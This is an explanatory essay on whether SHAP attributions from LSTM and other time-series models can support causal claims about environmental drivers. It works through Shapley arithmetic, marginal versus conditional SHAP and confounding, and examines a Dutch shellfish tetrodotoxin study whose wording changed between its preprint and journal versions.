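# Can SHAP values from time-series models support causal claims about environmental drivers?

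## SHAP values, sequence models and causal effects

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a way to interpret models too complex for even experts to follow. Environmental scientists now apply it to models trained on records of weather, water or pollution. They compute a SHAP value for every input, rank the inputs, and often call the highest-ranked ones the "drivers" of the outcome.

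The word "driver" is ordinarily causal. Calling rainfall a driver of floods means that with less rain there would be less flooding. *Ecology needs a causal overhaul* (Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt, 2025) likewise treats "shapes" and "impacts" as substitutes for "causes". A SHAP value, however, is computed from a trained model, so whether it can have a causal meaning depends on what the model learns in training and on what SHAP measures.

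### From a year of weather to one day's flow

Many environmental outcomes occur long after the weather that produced them. Snow that falls in December may reach the river in May. Researchers often model such delays with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, used LSTMs to predict the daily discharge of two American rivers, one in a snowy basin and one in a basin without snow. To predict a single day's discharge, the network receives 365 daily values for each of five weather variables (precipitation, solar radiation, minimum temperature, maximum temperature and vapour pressure), or 1,825 numbers in total.

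The network works through the window a day at a time and updates two lists of numbers, which in this model have ten entries each. The cell state, c, is the long-term memory. The hidden state, h, passes information from one day to the next. *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* (2025) gives the equations for a streamflow model of this kind, and the two that matter most are these:

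$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and g is the new content that could be added to the memory that day. The three gates, f, i and o, are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the day's weather and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory remains, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The input gate i sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. After the last day, a final layer computes the predicted discharge from the hidden state.

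A memory cell of this sort can fill through the winter and drain in spring, like a snowpack. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) explains that the cell computes its new memory from the old one by simple multiplication and addition, which helps keep training stable over long sequences. In the snowy basin, Kratzert and colleagues found that weather from up to 140 to 150 days earlier influenced predictions around the start of the melt, while in late summer the influence went back at most 10 to 20 days.

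Kratzert and colleagues trained the network by adjusting its weights to minimize the mean squared error over 15 years of records, then used a separate stretch of years to choose the final model. On the remaining years, the two models scored a respectable 0.76 and 0.72 on the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

Training adjusts the weights only to make predictions more accurate, and no step compares them with how water moves through a basin. Minimum temperature and vapour pressure tend to rise and fall together, so the error may hardly change whichever of the two the model relies on. Kratzert and colleagues note that many hydrologists, who want a model to work for the right reasons, have a low opinion of neural networks. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome among cases with the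 same inputs, written E[Y | X = x]. A well-trained model approximates that average, regardless of what produced it.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is already there. Let the players join one at a time, credit each with the change in the payoff at the moment of joining, and average that credit over every possible order of joining. The result is the player's Shapley value. For a set N of n players, where v(S) is the payoff that a group S earns without the others, player i receives

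$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what i adds to the group S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Within any one order, the players' contributions sum to the payoff of the full team minus the payoff of an empty one. The averages must therefore do the same:

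$$\sum_{i}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

Shapley values divide a payoff among players so that the shares add up to the whole, which is called the additivity property. A player who never changes the payoff gets zero, and two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.

SHAP treats a model's inputs as players in a game and its prediction as the payoff. Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so an "absent" input needs a stand-in value. The simplest is a fixed reference, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls the single-reference value. Suppose a model with inputs a and b computes f = 2a + b + ab. We want to explain the prediction for a = 1, b = 1, and the reference for both inputs is 0.

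| Inputs present | Values fed to the model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | a = 0, b = 0 | 0 |
| a only | a = 1, b = 0 | 2 |
| b only | a = 0, b = 1 | 1 |
| both | a = 1, b = 1 | 4 |

If a is added first, it raises the prediction by 2, and b then raises it by another 2. If b is added first, it raises the prediction by 1, and a then raises it by 3. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of 2.5 for a and 1.5 for b, which sum to 4, the gap between the prediction and the reference prediction. The product term ab contributes 1 only when both inputs have been added, and the averaging splits this equally between a and b.

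If the reference for b changes from 0 to 1 and everything else stays the same, adding b makes no difference, because its stand-in equals its actual value. Its SHAP value drops to 0 and a receives 3. The scores change even though the model and the case are the same, which is why Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the reference along with the scores. The calculation also doesn't depend on what a and b represent, or on whether either has anything to do with the outcome outside the model.

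In practice analysts usually replace the single reference with background data, a set of reference cases such as a sample of days from the training record. The software fills in the absent inputs from these cases and averages the resulting predictions. Lecture slides from the Interpretable Machine Learning course at LMU Munich describe KernelSHAP, a widely used version, as working with random draws of this kind. (Whether the draws should take account of the values still present is the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP.) With no inputs present, the payoff is then the average prediction, $\phi_0$, and additivity reads

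$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$$

Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They prove that, for a given way of filling in absent inputs, Shapley's formula is the only additive method that satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions. A missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. The proof justifies a way of dividing a prediction among inputs, but it doesn't show whether those inputs cause the predicted outcome.

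SHAP values take a lot of computation for sequence models. If each of the five weather variables in the river model counts as one player, there are 32 groups to evaluate. If each of the 1,825 daily readings counts as a player, there are 2 to the power of 1,825 groups, so software can only estimate the values from a sample of them.

A SHAP value is local, meaning that it applies to one input in one prediction. To rank inputs across a whole record, analysts commonly average the absolute values, and *$\phi$-Table* (2025) describes such rankings as the common format for global reports. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but the ranking no longer shows their direction. Averaging can also hide large but rare effects. An input that adds 10 units on one day in a hundred and nothing otherwise averages 0.1, so it ranks below an input that adds 0.2 every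 day. Someone studying floods may care most about that one day. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found the same problem in a model of mortality risk for 14,407 people, where some medical measurements with low overall rank mattered a great deal for a few individuals. They recommend plotting all the local values.

### Observing a variable and setting it

A causal effect is how the outcome in the world would change if a variable were set to another value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this idea. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average outcome if someone set X to x and let the rest of the system respond. It can differ a lot from E[Y | X = x], which is the average outcome among cases where X happens to equal x.

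Massmann, Gentine and Runge (2021), in *Causal inference for process understanding in Earth sciences*, show this with simulated clouds and sunlight. Aerosol (fine particles in the air) is evenly distributed between 0 and 1. More aerosol makes cloud more likely, because the particles help droplets form. Aerosol also reduces sunlight directly. Under a clear sky, sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre times (1 − aerosol). Cloud, when present, removes 40 per cent of the remaining sunlight.

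Under these rules, aerosol averages one half, so clear-sky sunlight averages 170 watts per square metre. Cloud removes 40 per cent of that, so its true effect is to reduce sunlight by 68 watts per square metre on average.

Comparing cloudy and clear days without adjusting for aerosol gives a different answer. Cloudy days tend to be hazier, with an average aerosol level of 2/3, compared with 1/3 on clear days. Sunlight therefore averages 340 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 68 on cloudy days and 340 × 2/3 ≈ 227 on clear days. The difference is about 159, more than twice the true effect. Massmann and colleagues found a difference of 158 in their simulated sample.

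A model trained on squared error with cloud cover as its only input would learn to predict those two averages, 68 and 227. Half the days are cloudy, so its average prediction is about 147. The SHAP value of cloud cover is then about −79 on a cloudy day and +79 on a clear one, again a gap of 159. These values describe the model exactly, but they are a badly wrong estimate of how clouds affect sunlight because the error was already in the averages the model learned.

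Massmann and colleagues recover the right answer by comparing cloudy and clear days at the same aerosol level, then averaging those comparisons over all aerosol levels:

$$E[S \mid do(C=c)]=\int E[S \mid C=c, A=a]\,P(a)\,da$$

Here S is sunlight, C is cloud and A is aerosol. The formula weights each aerosol level by how common it is across all days, whereas the naive comparison weights it by how common it is on cloudy days or on clear days. In the simulated data, the formula gives a sunlight loss of 67.7 watts per square metre.

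### Confounders, mediators, colliders and proxies

Aerosol in that simulation is a confounder, meaning that it affects both an input and the outcome and so makes them vary together. Confounders are common in field ecology. *Foundations and Future Directions for Causal Inference in Ecological Research* (Siegel and Dee, 2025) gives the example of grassland, where precipitation affects both the number of plant species and the amount of plant growth. An analyst who ignores precipitation will misjudge how much the number of species affects growth, and may get the direction of the effect wrong.

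A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. For example, rain raises a river partly by wetting the soil, because water from the next storm runs off saturated ground faster. If a model includes both rainfall and soil moisture, SHAP can attribute some of rainfall's effect to soil moisture. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, demonstrates this with simulated data on subscription renewals. In the simulation, sales calls raise renewals partly by leading to further interactions with the customer. When the model included both variables, SHAP attributed most of the calls' effect to the interactions and so understated the effect of a call.

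A collider is a variable that two others both affect. Comparing only cases with the same value of a collider can create an association between those two variables that doesn't otherwise exist. Franks and colleagues imagine a researcher who puts out more bird feeders where the forest is dense and also where there are many bird species. Among sites with many feeders, one with thin forest probably got them because it had many bird species, so thin forest and many species will seem to go together even if neither affects the other. Feeder density would still help predict bird diversity, so anyone choosing inputs for accuracy would be tempted to keep it.

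A proxy predicts the outcome because it stands in for something else. The calendar month helps to predict the flow of a snow-fed river because it stands in for temperature and melt, but the month itself has no effect on the flow. Dillon and colleagues also built a proxy into their simulation. They gave advertising spend no effect on renewal, but it correlates with two variables that do affect renewal, and it ranked among the top three of eight inputs by SHAP value.

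Analysts usually use the backdoor criterion to decide which variables to hold fixed and which to leave alone. They apply it to a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. A backdoor path is any route from the supposed cause to the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. In the sunlight example, it runs from cloud back to aerosol and on to sunlight. A set of measured variables meets the criterion if holding them fixed blocks every backdoor path and none of them is affected by the cause. This rules out mediators. Colliders need care because holding one fixed can open a path that was blocked.

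The confounder need not be among the variables held fixed. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) analyse a graph in which a hidden common cause reaches the outcome only through two measured variables, so holding those two fixed is enough to block the confounding. When no measured variable blocks the path, more data alone will not solve the problem. Massmann and colleagues stress this for the Earth sciences, where instruments record only part of the system's state. Time order helps somewhat, because later events cannot cause earlier ones, and past measurements may sometimes substitute for the missing state. A year-long input window might contain enough of these measurements, but that claim needs support from hydrology, because a low prediction error cannot establish it.

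The right set of control variables also depends on which cause is being studied. Soil moisture may confound the effect of one variable and mediate the effect of another. Ranking every available input from a single model treats them all alike. Franks and colleagues point out that this approach implicitly assumes that every input affects the outcome and that no input affects another.

### Three claims that sound alike

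A sentence such as "temperature was the most important driver" can mean at least three things:

- The model uses this input.
- The input helps to predict the outcome.
- Changing the variable would change the outcome.

The claim that a model uses an input is about model reliance, which is how much the trained model's output changes when that input is changed. Anyone with the model can test this by feeding in altered values. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the numbers that enter an algorithm from the real-world features those numbers record. The inputs cause the output in the sense that a computer calculates the output from them, regardless of how the real variables affect each other.

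An input helps a model predict if it reduces error on new data, but a model can keep using an input after it has stopped helping. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues describe a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. Early on, a variable recording atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) reduced the model's errors. As staff and technology changed, the variable became steadily less useful and eventually made the predictions worse. A model can also make almost no use of a useful input because another input carries the same information.

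The causal claim needs different evidence. Siegel and Dee illustrate this with tree cover in American cities and redlining, the historical practice of marking whole neighbourhoods as bad credit risks. Maps of the old districts and of today's trees are enough to test whether redlining predicts tree cover. To estimate its effect, they would add data on zoning, tree planting and residents' circumstances, and compare places on either side of the old boundaries. A real cause can also be useless for prediction. If a dam has released water at a constant rate throughout the record, no model can learn anything from the release rate, even though changing it would change the river.

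Methodologists have begun to classify importance scores in this way. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that scores differ in interpretation and provide information about the process behind the data only under certain conditions. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes functional, statistical and causal notions of importance, and argues that methods may give different results because they address different questions, even when none of them is faulty.

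Franks and colleagues go further and argue that heavy use of a predictor "tells us nothing about causation". That is a fair warning about inferring causes from a ranking alone, but SHAP values do sometimes match causal effects. In Dillon and colleagues' simulation, the SHAP values for the state of the economy closely followed its true effect because the economy varied independently of the other inputs and of everything unmeasured. Dillon and colleagues knew this because they had written the simulation. Researchers working with a river record have to argue that a driver varies independently in this way.

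## A monitoring study and the wording of its findings

Tetrodotoxin is a nerve poison best known from pufferfish. It can paralyse people who eat it and, at higher doses, stop their breathing. Food scientists long associated it with tropical waters, but since 2012 laboratories have regularly found it in European bivalves (shellfish such as mussels and oysters). Zuberovic Muratovic, Dharavath and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Paralytic Toxin, Tetrodotoxin, in Swedish Bivalve Shellfish*, write that it is unclear where the toxin comes from or how it accumulates, although recent studies link it to seawater warmer than 15 °C.

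In *Identifying environmental factors associated with tetrodotoxin contamination in bivalve mollusks*, Schoppema, van der Velden and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM on monitoring records from Zeeland, on the Dutch coast, and used SHAP values to rank its inputs. Their findings include sentences about the model and sentences about the sea, and they changed several of these between the preprint and the journal version. This makes the study a useful example of what a SHAP ranking can support.

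### Predicting toxin from weather and water

The official Dutch monitoring programme took 3,143 samples from Zeeland's shellfish beds between 2016 and 2023, and 331 of them (11 per cent) contained detectable toxin. Several samples often came from the same subregion on the same day. The model could not distinguish these, so the researchers kept only the one with the most toxin, which left 1,156. The outcome is therefore the highest toxin level measured in a subregion on a given day. Only 75 samples counted as positive, meaning they exceeded the "action limit" of 22 micrograms of toxin per kilogram, above which the authorities increase sampling to weekly.

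For each sample, the LSTM receives the preceding 35 days of weather and water data. The weather data come from a single station at Vlissingen and cover temperature, sunshine, solar radiation, wind and rain. The water data come from stations across Zeeland and include temperature, height, oxygen, acidity, chlorophyll, chloride and salinity. Some water variables have only one reading a month, so the researchers carried each reading forward for up to 30 days. They filled irregular gaps using the seven most similar records. They discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of readings for each water variable as outliers, so estimates could replace real readings from a spell of unusually fresh water.

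The researchers trained the network on data from 2016 to 2021, which included 47 contaminated samples, and chose the final version using data from 2022, which included 13. They then tested it on the 144 samples from 2023, of which 15 were contaminated. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.93, meaning that the model scores a randomly drawn contaminated sample above a randomly drawn clean one 93 per cent of the time. At the alarm threshold chosen on the 2022 data, it caught 14 of the 15 contaminated samples and correctly cleared 81 per cent of the clean ones. It therefore raised about 25 false alarms, which may be acceptable when the alternative is missing a neurotoxin.

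Testing on a later year is a sound design, and the result supports the claim that these inputs together predict contamination. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few positive samples. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AUC on the 2022 data ran from 0.79 to 0.98. The subregions also share one weather station, and positive samples may come from neighbouring beds in the same few weeks, so the 15 positives could represent fewer separate episodes.

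### Sunrise as a calendar

In the SHAP ranking for 2023, sunrise time comes first, followed by sun hours, sunset time, chloride, water temperature, global radiation (the solar energy that reaches the ground), water height and salinity. Schoppema and colleagues take the light-related inputs as evidence that solar intensity plays an important role in contamination. They add that the toxin may come from bacteria or algae, and that earlier studies found that most bacteria, phytoplankton and worms are more active when there is more sun.

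At a given place, however, sunrise and sunset times depend only on the date. They hardly differ from one year to the next, whether the spring is cloudy or sunny, so they indicate only the time of year. Over 35 days, their trend also distinguishes May, when sunrise is getting earlier, from late July, when it is getting later. Anything in Zeeland with a regular season could therefore explain their high rank, including water temperature, plankton blooms and the breeding cycle of the shellfish.

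The researchers note that contamination appears mainly in late spring and early summer, and not when days are of similar length in the second half of the year. Late May and late July, for example, have days of about equal length, so long days alone cannot be enough. If light matters, it must need some other condition that holds only earlier in the year. The researchers suggest that chloride, salinity and conductivity, together with temperature, might supply that condition. Another possibility is that day length has no effect and something else in May and June causes the contamination.

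Sun hours and global radiation are more informative than sunrise because they vary with the weather as well as the season. If sunshine had an effect of its own, a sunny May should have more toxin than a cloudy one. A ranking over the whole year doesn't isolate that effect, because much of the variation in sunshine is seasonal too.

Training another model on the date alone is one way to find out how much of a model's performance comes from the calendar. Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026) did this for mildew in a single vineyard in *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*. Their models had to warn of a new episode three to seven days before it began, and the test year had eight episodes. The LSTM results in the table are averages over five training runs.

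| Method | Inputs | Episodes detected, out of 8 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past rate for each month, no trained model | Month | 6 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | Date only | 7.0 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | Weather only | 4.0 | 0.65 |
| LSTM | Date and weather | 6.6 | 0.90 |

A simple table of monthly rates did better than an LSTM with weather data, and adding weather to the date did not improve the LSTM. Dimitrovski and colleagues then computed SHAP values for XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, trained on both kinds of input. The weather variables received 79 per cent of the total attribution and the date variables 21 per cent. Yet adding the weather had lowered this model's AUC from 0.842 to 0.755, while raising its F1 score, another accuracy measure, from 0.495 to 0.555. Evidently, a model can rely heavily on weather data that does little to improve its predictions. Part of the 79 per cent reflects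 the larger number of weather columns, and the average date column received more attribution than the average weather column.

With eight episodes, a difference of one means little. The vineyard's disease labels also come from records of fungicide spraying, which may follow the calendar. The shellfish study doesn't have that problem, because its outcome is a laboratory measurement. But the toxin appears at about the same time each year, so a date could predict it. Schoppema and colleagues compared their LSTM with three other learning algorithms and report that its AUC was 4 to 14 per cent better. A model trained only on sunrise and sunset would be a more useful comparison for the question of drivers. The researchers have published their data and the trained model, so others could run this comparison.

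The rank of sunrise also depends on the background data. A June sample's early sunrise stands out against the whole year but would score close to zero against other June samples. The main text of the article doesn't specify the background data, the SHAP variant or how the researchers turned 35 daily values into one score per input. Sunrise and sunset are also missing from the methods section's list of weather and water inputs, although they rank near the top. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies that covers all of these choices. If these details aren't reported, another team could recompute the ranking from the published model and get a different order without knowing why.

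### Chloride and fresh water

Schoppema and colleagues do consider confounding for chloride. Low chloride raised the model's predicted risk, but they point out that the chloride level in these waters depends on rain, evaporation and the opening of sluices, so a confounder might explain chloride's importance. Fresh water from upstream dilutes the salt. It may also carry nutrients and disturb the layering of the water, and either change could help the toxin-producing organism multiply.

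On a causal graph, this explanation has an arrow from freshwater inflow to chloride and a separate path from inflow through nutrients to the toxin. If no arrow leads from chloride to the toxin, adding salt without changing the inflow would leave contamination unchanged, and chloride would be only a proxy, though a useful one. Alternatively, low salinity might favour the organism, in which case adding salt would reduce contamination. Records that don't measure the inflow or its nutrients could fit both graphs equally well, and would then lead to the same trained model and the same SHAP values. The difference matters to water managers because cutting the nutrients in the inflow would help only if nutrients are the cause.

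The researchers raise this possibility only for chloride and salinity. But season is an even more obvious confounder for the light-related inputs, because it affects sunshine and almost everything else in an estuary.

### A significance test on the SHAP values

Schoppema and colleagues also used the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether their SHAP results were statistically significant. The test pairs each of the 15 contaminated samples with each of the 129 clean ones, giving 1,935 pairs. For a given input, U is the number of pairs in which the contaminated sample has the higher SHAP value. If both groups had the same distribution of SHAP values, U would tend to be about half the number of pairs. The p-value is the probability that two groups with the same distribution would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

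A low p-value therefore means that the model's attributions for an input differ between contaminated and clean samples. In an accurate model, the attributions for at least some inputs must differ, because they add up to predictions that separate the two groups. The test helps show which inputs account for the separation. Because it uses the laboratory results, it also gives some evidence that an input moves the predictions in the right direction. It doesn't compare contamination at different levels of the input with everything else held equal, which a causal question requires.

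Five of the six leading inputs had p-values below 0.05, and the sixth, water temperature, had p = 0.10. If the test used the 144 samples from 2023, the contaminated sample had the higher water temperature attribution in about 63 per cent of pairs. Between 65 and 66 per cent would have been significant, so the result is weak evidence that the attributions are the same in both groups.

In the journal version, the researchers nevertheless write that this result "challenges the simple temperature-dependent model" of contamination. The result can't challenge that model, because the test compared the attributions for temperature, not temperature's effect on the toxin. Suppose the toxin appears only in water above 15 °C, and most of the samples, clean and contaminated alike, come from water above that temperature. Temperature might then have similar SHAP values in both groups, and the test would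 find no difference, even though cooling the water below 15 °C would prevent every case. The model also has other inputs that follow the warmth of the season, such as air temperature and sunrise, and these may have received some of the attribution that would otherwise go to water temperature.

### From "contributed most" to "correlative relationships"

Schoppema, van der Velden and colleagues (2025) posted a preprint under the same title in November 2025, five months before the journal version. The table lists phrases from both versions and the claim each one amounts to. TTX stands for tetrodotoxin.

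| Wording | Where it appears | Claim | Support in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| "contributed most to TTX contamination" | Preprint abstract | These variables affect contamination | A SHAP ranking, which cannot establish this |
| "an important driver" | Preprint abstract | More sun hours cause more contamination | The ranking, plus earlier biology |
| "contributed most to TTX contamination detection" | Journal abstract | The model uses these inputs | The ranking, which is direct evidence |
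| "potential drivers" | Journal abstract | Light may affect contamination | The ranking, plus earlier biology |
| "correlative relationships" | Discussion in both versions | The inputs vary with contamination and may help to predict it | Accuracy on 2023 data for all inputs together, and the Mann–Whitney tests |

Adding "detection" turned a causal claim into a claim about the model, which the SHAP ranking supports. "Potential drivers" is fair as a hypothesis, but most of the support for it comes from the biology, because sunrise could rank just as high if it only indicated the time of year. To show that any one input helps predict contamination, the researchers would need to retrain the model without it and see whether the errors grow.

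The revision was uneven. In the journal version's discussion section, the researchers still refer to the important role of solar intensity and write that their findings "confirm the suspected importance of shallow waters", reasoning that more light reaches the bottom there. The listed inputs include water height but not the depth of the shellfish beds, so the model could not have compared shallow beds with deep ones. The journal version also adds the sentence about challenging the temperature-dependent model.

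Such wording is common in writing about attributions. Sarpong and Commey list three statements that have appeared in published applied papers and that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. One is that a feature caused the prediction. Another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. That can be false even for the model itself. In the earlier example, f = 2a + b + ab, the SHAP value of a is 2.5 when a and b are both 1, but raising a to 2 increases the prediction by 3. The third is that one feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon, as in the preprint's "contributed most to TTX contamination."

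Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling*, make a stronger claim than either version of the shellfish study. They predicted groundwater levels at wells in China's dry Heihe River Basin with an LSTM and a transformer (a network that compares all the steps of a sequence with one another). In both models, pumping and recharge had the highest SHAP values among the external inputs. At one well, they say, pumping lowered the predicted level and recharge raised it. They conclude that both models "correctly capture the core drivers and physical mechanisms".

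Chen and colleagues can call the ranking correct because hydrologists already knew that pumping lowers groundwater and recharge raises it. The agreement is a useful sign that the models haven't learned something absurd, but it doesn't help researchers recognise a wrong ranking when the right one is unknown, as it is for tetrodotoxin.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores for rain to a dry climate in which weather has little direct effect. That may be right, but rain also acts through recharge, so in a model that includes recharge, rain could get a low score even if it mattered a great deal. The models' high accuracy, with an R² of up to 0.989 (where 1 is a perfect fit), doesn't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues turned 276 monthly records into 841 by fitting smooth curves through them, and the next point on a smooth curve is fairly easy to predict from the points before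 it.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *ML-IAM v1.0*. They trained models to imitate integrated assessment models, the large simulations of economies, energy use and emissions that inform climate policy. For carbon dioxide, their LSTM relied most on the carbon price, and higher prices lowered the predicted emissions. They write that SHAP values indicate associations, not causal relationships, that the values for their neural networks can vary with the choice of background samples, and that readers should treat the patterns as suggestive. They still go on to call the carbon price the leading "driver".

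The same ambivalence appears in the wider field. In *Bridging the Gap*, a review of explainable AI in Earth system science, Huang, Jiang and colleagues found 863 publications, more than 300 of them from 2024. In the introduction, they list "causal drivers" among the things that SHAP and similar methods help to identify, but later warn against equating feature importance with physical causality.

### What SHAP can do for a monitoring programme

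A monitoring programme can do much of its work without knowing causes. Schoppema and colleagues propose using the model to decide when to sample more often, and accurate predictions are enough for that. A causal claim is needed to prevent contamination, for instance by moving the beds or operating the sluices differently.

SHAP is useful for checking a model before people depend on it. The high rank of sunrise suggests that the shellfish model relies heavily on the date. Such a model might keep issuing warnings at the usual time of year even if warmer water shifted the toxin season. Schoppema and colleagues recommend testing it on future samples in case climate change has altered the environmental baseline, and the SHAP ranking is a specific reason to do so.

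Shin and colleagues found a less obvious shortcut in their LSTM, whose top inputs included indicators that mark other inputs as missing. Different integrated assessment models report different variables, so a gap helps identify which simulation produced a record. They consider this legitimate in a model meant to imitate those simulations, but caution that a high rank for the indicator doesn't make the missing variable an important driver. In a monitoring record, a similar pattern could be a fault worth correcting. For example, if a sensor tended to fail in winter, a model might use the gaps in its data to infer the season.

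Local SHAP values can also help investigate individual errors. The shellfish model missed only one contaminated sample in 2023, assigning it a probability of 0.21, compared with an average of 0.58 for contaminated samples. The sample's SHAP values differed in direction from those of the average contaminated sample for every input except water temperature. Some difference was inevitable, because a lower prediction requires a lower SHAP value for at least one input. Investigators can still use these values to see which conditions the model treated as unlike those of a typical case. They could then recheck the measurements or consider whether the toxin had a different source.

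A SHAP ranking can also guide decisions about what to measure. Schoppema and colleagues recommend that monitoring programmes record chloride, salinity, conductivity and water clarity. A programme that plans to use the current model has good reason to keep collecting the inputs the model relies on. Dropping a low-ranked input is riskier. Chloride, salinity and conductivity all reflect how salty the water is, so the importance that any one of them could have had alone may be divided among them. Retraining the model without an input would show whether the programme can do without it.

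Water clarity was not among the listed inputs, but measuring it would help test the hypothesis that light promotes contamination. Murky water lets less light through, so if the hypothesis is right, beds in clear water should contain more toxin than beds in murky water at the same date, temperature and salinity. If monitoring found no such difference, that would be evidence against light as a cause.

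## What a SHAP value says about a trained model

SHAP has two main versions, which differ in how the software fills in the inputs it treats as absent. This difference affects what a score means, and the two versions can give different scores for the same model, prediction and background data. One version is called "interventional SHAP", which readers can easily take to mean that its scores measure causal effects in the world.

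### Two ways to fill in an absent input

Suppose a model predicts a river's flow from a single day's weather, and an analyst wants to explain its prediction for a day with a maximum temperature of 25 °C, using ten years of daily records as background data. To calculate the payoff when only maximum temperature is present, the software still needs values for rain, sunshine and the model's other inputs.

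Marginal SHAP uses every background day, including the winter ones. The software overwrites each day's maximum temperature with 25 °C, leaves the other values alone and averages the model's predictions. Conditional SHAP uses only the days when the maximum really was close to 25 °C, so the other inputs take values that go with a warm day. If $x_S$ stands for the values of the present inputs and $X_{\bar S}$ for the absent inputs, the two payoffs are

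$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Both versions use the same Shapley formula. They agree if the inputs vary independently, because the condition then makes no difference, but weather variables are rarely independent.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional payoff. Because that payoff is hard to compute, they assumed the inputs were independent and approximated it with the marginal payoff. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common software packages use the marginal version, so an analyst who keeps the default settings will usually get marginal values.

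### An input the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a small model, f = x₁, which receives a second input, x₂, but does not use it. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. The table shows the payoffs when both inputs are 1.

| Inputs present | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
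| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x₂ is present alone. In that case, marginal SHAP draws x₁ from the whole dataset, where it averages 1/2. Conditional SHAP draws x₁ only from cases where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is always 1 in those cases.

With marginal payoffs, x₁ adds 1/2 whenever it joins and x₂ adds nothing, so the SHAP values are 1/2 and 0. With conditional payoffs, whichever input joins first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 1/4, even though the model ignores x₂. x₂'s nonzero value is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, because x₂ changes the conditional payoff even though it never changes f.

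Weaker correlations have a smaller effect of the same kind. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional SHAP value for a linear model, f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, whose inputs have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ:

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\right)$$

The marginal SHAP value is β₁x₁. Suppose a model has a weight of 1 on vapour pressure and 0 on minimum temperature. The two variables have a correlation of 0.8, and both are one standard deviation above average. Marginal SHAP assigns 1 to vapour pressure and 0 to minimum temperature, while conditional SHAP assigns them 0.6 and 0.4.

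### An intervention on the program

Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that marginal SHAP is the right version. In their view, an attribution should measure how far each input is responsible for the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. Measuring this requires knowing what would happen to the output if someone set some of the inputs to particular values.

Their next premise is that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the properties those inputs record are related. The water temperature entered in the shellfish model is normally the measured value, but someone can type in 18 °C when the water was at 12 °C.

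The other columns still contain what the instruments recorded, so they keep their usual distribution, including their correlations with one another. Nothing confounds the relation between the typed number and the output, because the weather had no influence on what the person typed. It follows that

$$E\bigl[\hat Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $\hat Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal payoff, so marginal SHAP really does measure the results of interventions. They are interventions on the program, though. Janzing and colleagues explain in a footnote that the Y in their equation is the output of the system and not a property of the external world. They even allow that the predicted property might cause the inputs. An algal bloom, for example, changes the oxygen content of the water. A model could predict blooms from oxygen readings,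 and changing the reading would change the prediction, but the bloom would stay the same.

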